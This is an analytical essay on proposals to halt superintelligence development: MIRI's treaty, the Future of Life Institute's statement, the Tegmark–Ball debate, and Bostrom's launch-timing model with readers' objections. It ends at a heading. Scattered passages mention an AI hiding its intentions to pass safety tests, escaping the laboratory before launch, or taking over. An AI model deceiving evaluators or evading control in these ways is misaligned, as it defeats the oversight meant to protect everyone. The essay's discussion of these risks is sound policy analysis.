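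Nate Soares suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and instead enhance human intelligence or copy human brains into computers (whole-brain emulation). Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe that people should not attempt to solve alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence, and that smarter people should do it later. Their colleagues at MIRI have varying degrees of hope about alignment research by people as they are now.

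MIRI says that this route, making people smarter, is much less risky and that success would be easier to recognise. A committee that can't tell whether an AI is hiding its intentions could probably tell whether a person had become much better at mathematics. MIRI also thinks that smarter people could provide many of the near-term benefits of AGI, including protection against other existential risks. If so, people would give up less during a long halt.

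But the plan may need technologies that people also want to ban. Editing embryos is one way to raise intelligence, and many countries prohibit heritable editing even to prevent disease. A public frightened enough to halt AI might also oppose engineering children to be geniuses. Such children would also need about twenty years before they could do research. Choosing among existing embryos or enhancing adults might meet less resistance, but nobody knows how much smarter either could make people.

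Copying brains into computers could conflict with the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares drafted. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. A copied human brain would fit this definition. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, one copy running at normal speed would need about six times the computing power that the treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster of chips. Governments could make an exception, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad, but their exit from the halt would depend on such an exception.

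### A treaty with no end date

Countries that joined Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. An International Superintelligence Agency would monitor large clusters of AI chips and restrict research that could make AI more capable. The treaty would have "unlimited duration".

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whatever its goals. The treaty would therefore forbid researchers to build a superintelligence even if they had solved alignment and knew how to build one that everyone trusted.

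The agency's council could change the limits on computing and research by majority vote. It would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, none with a veto. Ten members would be a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The council could therefore relax many of the rules fairly easily, but it could not remove the ban on superintelligence itself.

Removing that ban would require an amendment, which any single country could block. If the council recommended the change, it would pass unless a country objected within 90 days. If 150 countries had joined and each independently had a 99% chance of not objecting, the chance that none would object would be about 22%. In practice, governments would influence one another, and powerful countries could put pressure on a lone objector.

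Yudkowsky and Soares made their proposed treaty hard to amend so that short-term pressure could not weaken it. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, but their rule is stricter than that treaty's, which allows a majority of members to approve an amendment if the majority includes the nuclear powers and the members of the IAEA's board.

A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, other countries could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack them militarily. Bostrom had not explained how every country able to build AGI could become locked into the same orthodoxy against it, but under this treaty they would not have to share one. A government that no longer feared superintelligence would still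 be bound if one other government objected and the rest were willing to enforce the rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares did not include a plan for resuming development. They thought it would be much harder for countries to agree on a vision of the future than on stopping the race, and that governments could negotiate the next steps separately. They also pointed out that countries sometimes replace treaties that have no end date. If all the major powers wanted to build superintelligence, they would probably write a new treaty. But it would be easier to agree on exit terms before signing, when every country still has something to bargain with. After signing, a country that is content with the halt can refuse to discuss ending it.

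MIRI's proposed agreement of November 2025 gives the United States and China a larger role in checking compliance and relies less on a central agency. When MIRI announced it on LessWrong in *New report*, readers argued about whether it offered a way to end the halt. Some preferred a "controlled takeoff", in which governments slow AI down and supervise it while researchers use the most powerful systems they can safely control to work on alignment. A reader who defended MIRI's approach did not see why a controlled takeoff offered a clearer way out. This reader said an international body could judge for itself once developers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and thought any more specific plan written now would be fake.

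A supporter of controlled takeoff replied that if the international body began to approve new systems, the result would be much the same as a controlled takeoff. But the supporter saw it as a major drawback that MIRI's agreement would slow the research that could produce good safety cases. Another reader thought that safety researchers could ask the international body for more computing power, and that independent experts could check whether they needed it. But if the body refused every request that might make AI more capable, it would prevent researchers from collecting the evidence it was waiting for.

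MIRI said the agreement allows for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but still not be enough. One reader complained that its report blurred the difference between needing to halt for decades and possibly needing to, which affects whether the exit should depend on a date or on evidence. MIRI also said that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, world leaders would probably want years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and mass unemployment. No laboratory result can show that a society is ready for mass unemployment, so the halt could continue long after AI became safe.

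A halt like this might also collapse. The supporter of controlled takeoff said that such arrangements often broke down in war games. If real governments behaved the same way, the halt would probably not become permanent, but it might end in a sudden race instead of a careful decision.

Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty under which countries would start a pause when their AI safety institutes, the official bodies that test AI systems, judged the risks unacceptable. This makes a pause less likely to continue out of habit, because experts would already be responsible for measuring the danger that justified it. But the treaty would protect people only if those experts noticed the danger in time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to stop now because they doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

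### "Broad scientific consensus"

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people will do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, had signed it.

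The institute does not define either condition or say who would judge whether they have been met. A consensus that people "will" build superintelligence safely would also have to cover developers' conduct, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a particular company would follow it. If "broad" means nine in ten experts, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place.

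Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the institute, defended the statement in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. Liron Shapira hosted the debate on his podcast, Doom Debates, as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and test them in a controlled setting to find out whether it is safe, because they could not learn this by speculating. If governments allowed only one approved group to do this, that group would have a monopoly, which Ball thought could itself be dangerous.

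Tegmark answered by describing a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. Companies would have to persuade independent experts with no financial interest in the decision that a powerful AI system would not, for example, overthrow the government or help terrorists make biological weapons. A company that failed could improve the system and try again. Tegmark thought this would make companies compete on safety, and that the law would not need to define superintelligence.

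An approval system like the FDA's is much easier to get out of than a prohibition on development. The FDA lets companies make drugs and test them on volunteers, under supervision, before it decides whether they can sell them. The statement would stop companies from developing superintelligence at all, so they would have nothing to test. Ball noticed the difference and said that Tegmark was really proposing a licensing system. He added at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

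Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because companies need permission before they start building a reactor. Tegmark said they have to calculate that a meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can base this calculation on existing tests of pumps, valves and pipes. Ball made a similar point about aircraft, which regulators approve largely through standards for individual parts. He asked what the equivalent would be for an AI system that can do almost anything, and Tegmark did not have a detailed answer. If nobody can find one, a ban that depends on such a calculation will continue whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

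Tegmark's example of a harmful medicine was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 worldwide. Very few were in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. Her refusal is a better argument for his kind of regulator than the one he gave. Thalidomide's later history is also encouraging for people who fear permanent bans, because the FDA approved it in 1998, under strict controls, for a painful complication of leprosy. But doctors in other countries had used it against leprosy for decades, so they already knew it worked. If the whole world banned superintelligence, no other country could provide that kind of evidence.

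Ball had a different worry about the FDA. The agency designed its trials for diseases that behave similarly across large groups of people, but doctors now think that cancer, for example, differs so much between patients that treatments often need to be personal. He said the old system is hard to change because the people who run it have an interest in keeping it. An AI regulator might likewise keep demanding the wrong kind of evidence long after scientists have learned what to look for.

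Ball preferred to let standards grow out of experience, with lawsuits dealing with harm in the meantime. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars, but said some technologies are too dangerous to learn about through mistakes. He said nobody would sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and wait to see what happened. When Ball said an AI company would be liable for the harm it caused, Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone was dead. Ball conceded that lawsuits are no help against extinction, and that liability works badly for rare, enormous disasters. He was open to requiring AI companies to give certain guarantees about their tests, depending on the details.

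Tegmark's argument that people should act in advance to prevent such a disaster is compatible with Ball's argument that a badly designed regulator could keep the wrong rules for decades. If both are right, a halt should probably allow supervised experiments and regular changes to the test that AI must pass. The Statement on Superintelligence provides for neither, though its supporters could include both when they write a law.

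### "Strong public buy-in"

The case for requiring public support is that superintelligence would change everyone's life and might end it, so a few scientists and companies should not decide alone. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a similar point about consent against Bostrom in 2026. Requiring public support also guards against experts who are too close to the industry.

But the institute does not say whose support counts, or how to measure it. A vote in the US Congress, a worldwide poll and a referendum in every country could all have different results. If every country's public has to agree, one country can prevent the rest from ending the halt, much as in Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty.

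According to Tegmark, a new poll had found that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He did not give the question's wording, and people who oppose a race might support slower development. Stop AI cites a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. If "strong" support for ending a halt means 60% of the public, at least 23% of the public would have to change their minds, even if everyone else was already in favour.

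Public fear might fade during a long halt because nothing terrible would happen, but this would not necessarily produce strong support for building superintelligence. People who had stopped thinking about it would have no particular wish to build it. A parliament can usually repeal a law once voters no longer care about it, but the Future of Life Institute's condition for lifting the ban is active public support, so the ban could remain after the fear that led to it had faded.

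Some people would still have reasons to refuse even if they stopped being afraid. Tegmark said he had talked to many of the statement's first signers and that their motives differed. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that losing control of AI would threaten national security. Others, from Bannon on the right to Bernie Sanders on the left, feared that workers would come to depend on handouts from the government or AI companies. Some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, and did not see why they should help atheists build a god. Better safety research might satisfy Mullen, but a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly could still put everyone out of work.

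Ball made this point with a thought experiment. Suppose the nine justices of the US Supreme Court had to vote only on whether each new AI model was likely to take over the world. Ball thought they would vote nine to nothing that a safe and useful future model was not, even if it replaced some workers. But if the law gave the decision to a committee of union representatives and other interested groups, and required them to consider jobs and the economy too, they might well block the model. Ball expected democratic politics to produce something more like the committee.

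Tegmark agreed that people had many different concerns. He said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good numerical case that a system will not overthrow the US government. This would be much easier to meet than the second condition in his institute's statement, because the regulator would have to allow a system that met it even if people disapproved of the system for other reasons.

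He defended the statement's vagueness as deliberate. People agreed that child pornography should be illegal, he said, before experts worked out how to define a child or pornography. He hoped that public agreement about superintelligence would likewise give lawmakers the will to work out the details. This is a reasonable way to start a ban but a poor model for ending one, because nobody who supported a law against child pornography expected it to be temporary, so they didn't have to agree in advance on when to repeal it.

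Two conditions are also harder to meet than one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that scientists will eventually agree that superintelligence is safe, and an independent 90% chance that the public will eventually support building it. The chance that both will happen is then 81%, which leaves a 19% chance that the ban will be permanent. By the calculation based on *Astronomical Waste*, someone who thinks a halt would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60% should reject it if the chance of its never ending is above about 17%. They would accept either condition alone, but not both. A scientific consensus would probably win over some of the public, which would make the combined risk lower than 19%, but it would do little to persuade people whose objections have nothing to do with safety.

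Neither debater's position depended much on these details. Tegmark thought there was more than a 90% chance that people would lose control of superintelligence if governments did not regulate it. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at about 0.01%. If Ball is right, a halt can reduce the risk by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. Even someone who thinks never building superintelligence is only 2% as bad as extinction, the bottom of the range implied by Zvi Mowshowitz's answers, should then reject a halt with a 1% chance of becoming permanent. If Tegmark is right, a halt could be worthwhile even with a large chance of never ending. The conditions matter most to people whose estimates fall between these extremes.

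Ball was most afraid of tyranny. He could imagine a small group controlling a powerful technology, with a protected middle class below them and a large underclass that had little say over its own life. He thought licensing would make this substantially more likely. Bostrom had feared that governments would ban new AI and use what they already had to stay in power. In Ball's version, the state might stop most people from building advanced AI but let a favoured few continue, so humanity would get superintelligence but most people would not share in its benefits. A government could abuse an exit condition in the same way, by declaring it met only for its friends.

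### Who wants "never"

MIRI's leaders do not want a permanent ban, although their halt could last for decades and their treaty would be hard to end. A reader commenting on *New report* defended them by noting that they had repeatedly called never building superintelligence an existential catastrophe. PauseAI would accept never building it if alignment turned out to be impossible. The Future of Life Institute's statement leaves the outcome to scientists and the public. Of these groups, only Stop AI asks for a ban that nobody could ever lift, mainly because it thinks AGI cannot be proved safe.

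Stop AI also opposes AGI because it says that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence", and because it expects mass unemployment to leave people without a purpose. These reasons would apply even if AGI were perfectly safe. In line with this view, Stop AI would also ban AI-generated images, audio, video and text, and let the members of any profession vote to keep out AI tools that threatened their jobs.

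A petition on Change.org, *Stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, demands "a complete and permanent ban" for a reason that concerns power. It argues that ordinary people can make rulers listen because society needs their work and they can refuse to do it. If AI did all the work, the ruling class would have no reason to listen to them. Someone with this worry could not easily trust a promise to share the benefits, because its makers could break it once they no longer needed anyone's work. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they have a lot of political influence in many democracies although most no longer work. But the police, soldiers and officials who uphold their right to vote are workers, and AI might replace them too. Better safety research would not answer this worry, but laws that spread ownership and control of AI might, if people had good reason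 to believe the laws would last.

Tegmark's position is less clear. When Ball asked for gradual standards, Tegmark said that if people could build superintelligence safely in twenty years, it would be much better to use controllable tools until then than to sprint to build it in three. That implies a long but temporary delay. But in his closing statement he said that people had worked for hundreds of thousands of years to become captains of their own ship, and that it would be "incredibly unambitious" to build something that takes over. He wanted people to remain in charge and AI to remain a tool, and he thought humanity could still prosper for billions of years and spread into the cosmos. He described this future as "cooler than sci-fi authors could imagine", while Bostrom would count a future with only tools as a tragedy. If Tegmark meant that superintelligence would always take control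 away from people, a scientific consensus about safety would not be a reason to build it. If he meant only a superintelligence that people don't know how to control, learning to control it would remove his objection.

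## Early 2026: Bostrom's calculation of what delay costs, and the objections to it

Max Tegmark was willing to wait twenty years or more for superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom calculated what people already alive would lose during such a wait. He counted only them, and about 170,000 of them die every day. In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, he had counted everyone who might ever live, which made a delay of centuries look trivial.

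Bostrom compared building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die during surgery but will die soon without it. He thought this was a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some critics use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had written that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since old age and disease will kill people alive today.

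### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumed that the average living person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If x is the chance that it goes badly, launching raises life expectancy when

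(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Life expectancy is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the possible outcomes differ here. A 97% chance of dying today and a 3% chance of living 1,400 years average out to 42 years.

The threshold depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve life. If it raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, launching would be worthwhile only at risks below 33%, or below 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom told a reader on LessWrong that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is very dangerous, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite.

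For someone who cares only about the expected number of years lived by existing people, a permanent ban is therefore 97% as bad as extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz's answers had implied a figure far below 50%.

### How long to wait

People could also wait and make AI safer first. Appendix A of Bostrom's paper gives a formula for the best time to launch. It uses four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
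- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

If people launch after t years, the expected remaining life of someone alive today is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

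The first part is the time the person can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest when

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 18.6% if safety improves by 10% a year. Above that level, another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to deaths during the year, and below it the work saves less. A risk that starts at 20% takes about eight months to fall to 18.6%, and one that starts at 50% takes about 9.4 years.

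Bostrom's paper gives the waits in the table below. The other figures are calculated from his formula, assuming the same 10% yearly progress. If the chance that a wait becomes a permanent ban is higher than the figure in the last column, launching immediately would be the better choice.

| Risk today | Best wait | Expected years if people launch now | Expected years at the best time | Expected years if they never launch | Highest tolerable chance that the wait never ends |
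|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 1,120 | 1,121 | 40 | 0.08% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 700 | 910 | 40 | 24% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 70 | 787 | 40 | 96% |

If the risk is 50%, a permanent ban is the worst choice. It leaves people with 40 expected years of life, while even a reckless launch would give them 700. If the risk is 20%, the ideal pause adds only about ten months to life expectancy, so it isn't worthwhile if the chance that it never ends is more than about one in 1,300. Someone whose estimate of the risk is close to MIRI's can accept a pause that will almost certainly be permanent.

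The bottom row depends on safety work continuing to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people at today's level of intelligence can solve alignment. If the risk stayed at 95% forever, launching would still give 70 expected years, against 40 for never launching, so under the model launching is better. At 99%, launching would give only 14 years, and never launching is better.

Waiting too long also greatly reduces how long people now alive can expect to live. With a starting risk of 50%, they can expect 813 years of life with a launch after twenty years, 429 after fifty and 152 after a hundred. A halt of about 28 years is no better for them than launching today. For them, a permanent ban therefore differs from a long halt only in degree, and a century's halt already takes away most of what they could have gained.

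### Discounting, better lives and fear of losing

The simple model values a year of life more than 1,300 years from now as much as next year. Bostrom then applied a discount rate of 3% a year, so that later years counted for less. He also tried making life after superintelligence twice as good as life now. He added risk aversion as well, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Using estimates from health economics, he made each extra year worth slightly less than the one before.

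The table adds these assumptions one at a time, again with safety improving by 10% a year. The waits are Bostrom's, and the thresholds in the second column are calculated from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
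| The same, and life becomes twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and people are averse to risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The best wait changes by only a few years, which supports Bostrom's claim that the overall pattern is robust. The comparison with a permanent ban is much less stable. With a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones, while an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. If the risk is 50%, launching now is worth about 16, so someone with these preferences would choose even a permanent pause over an immediate launch. A permanent ban becomes the worst choice again if life after superintelligence is twice as good.

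Discounting also greatly lengthens the wait when safety research is slow. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, then without discounting it is best to launch immediately. With a 3% discount rate, it is best to wait 29 years, or 93 years if the risk is 95%.

The best launch date for a person depends on their age. In the same formula, without discounting, someone with eight years left should favour launching immediately at any risk below about 54%, while someone with sixty years left who faces a 50% risk should want to wait almost thirteen years. Bostrom expected the sick, the poor and the unhappy to gain from an early launch as well, because they have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, makes the best date for society as a whole earlier.

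Bostrom considered the opposite idea, that a life is complete at about seventy and gains little after that. This would make the best wait much longer, because an early launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan and offer the old almost nothing. He rejected the idea because people judge old age by the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and superintelligence might remove both. He also cited a study that asked hospital patients aged eighty and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would part with a month or less.

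Bostrom thought it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch AGI if people became confident that medicine, without superintelligence, would slow ageing by 90% within five years, since most of them would still be alive at the launch. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom had modelled the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was. The omission matters because a treatment for ageing would remove most of the harm of a long halt. In the comments, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would justify a longer wait, but he said progress on ageing had been slow and hardly anyone had signed up for cryonics.

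### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separated the years before AGI is possible from a pause after it exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expected safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them, and then to slow as they ran out of easy problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on.

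The best pause usually ends when one of the faster stages ends. Suppose AGI arrives ten years from now and safety improves by 10% a year until then. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about four months. Even if the risk today is 99%, the best pause is only 1.3 years. If AGI existed today, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a risk of 20% and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more.

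Bostrom also calculated what to do if people could speed up the arrival of AGI. If it would otherwise take five years and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than expected. If the risk is 80%, it is better not to speed up AGI, and to pause for two or three years once it arrives. He summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then take care over launching it.

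Most pause advocates want to stop before anyone builds AGI, while Bostrom would pause afterwards, when he thinks each month of research is worth most. Dean Ball had also told Tegmark that researchers could not learn whether superintelligence was safe without building large parts of it. But the rates in Bostrom's model are guesses, and nobody has studied an AGI to check them. The model also assumes that AI can kill everyone only at launch, so somebody who thinks an AGI might escape from the laboratory before then would see more danger in building one quickly.

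Bostrom then added safety tests to his calculation. In this version nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the remaining risk by a fifth. People launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Compared with the best pause of fixed length, the tests moved the average launch about two years earlier in one scenario and about two years later in another. They always made people better off on average, though by less than 4%.

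This halt has an exit condition, and Bostrom warned that it helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the test results. His tests are also unusually reliable, since a system with a 95% chance of killing everyone fails them 95% of the time. However, Matthew Barnett had pointed out that many people expect a dangerous system to pass by hiding its intentions.

Bostrom did not present any of this as a policy. He wrote that nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and he listed many ways an attempt to pause could backfire, including by becoming permanent.

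### If future people count

Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work, which he told LessWrong readers "might never get done". His older argument shows how much that view would change the result. Suppose humanity could have a future of a billion years, the risk today is 50%, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Ignoring every other danger, the best wait would be about 170 years, by which time the risk would be roughly one in a hundred million. The wait would use up less than a five-millionth of the future, but almost everyone now alive would die before it ended.

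On both views, a permanent ban looks terrible in this case. A halt of a century or two does little harm on the impersonal view, but for people alive today it is nearly as bad as a permanent ban.

The impersonal view also makes a risky pause easier to accept, because the pause achieves more on that view. With a 50% risk today, someone who counts future people could accept a nearly 50% chance that the pause never ends, while someone who counts only existing people, and does not discount, should accept at most 24%. In this example, the fear of a permanent ban is therefore a stronger reason against pausing for people who do not care about the distant future than for people who do.

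### Objections to the 97% figure

One LessWrong reader cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that P(doom) could also mean the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies has the same value in the simple model as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. The reader expected nearly everyone to find the second option horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children.

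Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. His later models also account for factors such as risk aversion. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He also said that some people object to outcomes in which a few live for centuries and the rest die.

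That is a fair defence of the simple model, but he writes in his abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The reader also pointed out that, in the models that allow waiting, the best launch date can leave a large risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it is still 32%.

Other readers objected that the model has only two outcomes, a long life or a quick death. One thought an AI that obeyed a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than dying. The formula can't represent this because it has no values below zero. Another questioned whether everyone would get the new medicine. If only about 3,000 billionaires got it and lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy across eight billion people would rise by less than five hours, and even a one-in-50,000 risk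 would be too high.

Another reader objected that Bostrom had compared superintelligence only with no progress, when people might get much of the benefit from narrower AI and better institutions, which is close to what Tegmark hoped for. If they did, the 40-year figure in the comparison would rise and the threshold would fall.

### Do people care only about themselves?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model leaves out things ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He said the comparison with surgery ignored the patient's wishes and let a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. He also expected people to cite the paper as showing that faster AI was desirable, even though its calculation set aside most of the moral and practical problems.

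In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He wanted to work out its implications because it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where different moral theories share influence. He had considered people's love for their children, but thought that love for their parents, who have less time to wait, was a reason for less delay. He admitted that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had put off. He also said it was plausible that the paper would be quoted loosely, and that he was not good at staying on message.

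Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He compared the view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others to avoid it. If earlier generations had followed it, he said, they would have staked everything on any small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He thought the choice of view determined the answer before any mathematics was done, and that Bostrom should have stated it at the start and explained how much depended on it. Instead, some of the most quotable sentences, such as the one about surgery, didn't mention that they depended on this view.

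Bostrom asked what could be more up front than the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that existing people care about the future, so considerations for them are not the same as a person-affecting view. He imagined telling a politician that everyone in the world had become infertile but would live happily until they died. He thought nearly any politician would call this a catastrophe, while the paper's view gives no reason to mind.

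Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the current population than on its distant descendants, and may even make future people worse off by leaving them debts. Another reader agreed that most people put their own families first, and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked directly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka accepted that people do not give the future the same weight as the present, but objected that the model gives the future no weight.

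One reader recalculated Bostrom's waiting times, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety improving by 10% a year, they would wait eleven years instead of eight months, and could still expect about 1,008 more years of life. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. With the same sacrifice, every wait in Bostrom's basic table was at least four years. If people would give up half, every wait was at least 28 years.

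The case for rushing is therefore fragile, because a modest concern for future people is enough to lengthen the best pause from months to a decade. The case against a permanent ban mostly holds, because even with the larger sacrifice, the reader's calculation favored never launching only in some cases where the risk fell by 0.1% a year or not at all. The reader also found a misprint in Bostrom's table, which gives 14 years as the best wait when a risk of 95% falls by 1% a year. The correct figure is about 31 years.

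A reader also suggested that if the best plan today is to wait three years, the same calculation will give the same answer next year, so nobody will ever launch. This does not happen in the basic model, because a year of safety work lowers the risk. The remaining wait is then a year shorter, and people launch when the risk falls to a fixed level.

### Consent

Olle Häggström had long counted Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he called the paper a bit of a shock, although he had noticed hints of the same position in an interview Bostrom gave in October 2025. He described the paper's support for accelerating AI as abhorrent in the present circumstances.

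Häggström thought that by announcing a limited perspective, Bostrom had given himself a way to disown the conclusions. If anyone objected that launching early was reckless, Bostrom could answer that he had only worked out the implications of one view. Häggström insisted that a researcher is responsible for which analysis he publishes now and which he postpones, especially when the postponed one might come too late. Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong by saying that his earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view, and that philosophers commonly work out what a position implies without endorsing it. But the order of publication does matter if, as Häggström feared, policymakers and the heads of AI companies use the paper to justify going faster.

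Häggström also doubted that the model described what people want. He expected that the average person, offered the chance to live to a thousand, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. A defender of the model might say that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström called this paternalism. He did not object to all paternalism, but he objected to the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He had no survey to support his guess about the average person. Still, people refuse much smaller gambles, and Bostrom's own adjustment for risk aversion lowers the threshold only from 72% to 61%.

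In a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström had argued that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent. He conceded that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, which even he might think was too much, and asked instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and Häggström thought the omission suggested "a shockingly elitist mindset".

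A LessWrong reader made the related point that a heart patient risks only their own life, while a failed launch would kill everyone else too. Bostrom had told Kulveit that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that somebody can still analyse the choice to help them, and that the same is possible for AI whoever ought to decide. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that were not the most legitimate, and thought the practical question was how people could nudge those processes.

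That explains why he studied the trade-off without asking who should decide, but it does not answer Häggström's demand. Yet a halt also imposes a choice on people who did not agree to it, including old and sick people who would rather take the risk. If a majority would accept superintelligence only once the chance of extinction was below 1%, and that chance is now 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the majority would not vote for it for about 37 years. In Bostrom's model, about 60% of people alive today would have died by then.

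## Early 2026: how a temporary pause could become permanent

The formulas in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best launch date on the assumption that somebody could choose a date and keep to it. Near the end, under the heading "Theory of second best", Bostrom drops that assumption. Economists use the phrase for the finding that when one condition of an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the others can make things worse. Bostrom warns that methods that might achieve the ideal date could also lead to a much worse one.

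Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The last is that a halt "initially sold as a brief moratorium", to give safety research and society time to catch up, turns into "a de facto permaban". Governments might also keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. He gives no probability for any of the fourteen.

Several of the fourteen dangers are incompatible with a permanent ban, because in them somebody eventually builds superintelligence. Work might move to secret programmes or less scrupulous countries, treaty members might cheat, or the halt might last only until ordinary computers could run a superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in 2023 that critics of caution called AI both unstoppable and in danger of being stopped for good. Bostrom mostly avoids this contradiction by explaining which kinds of pause lead to which failures.

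### "Not today"

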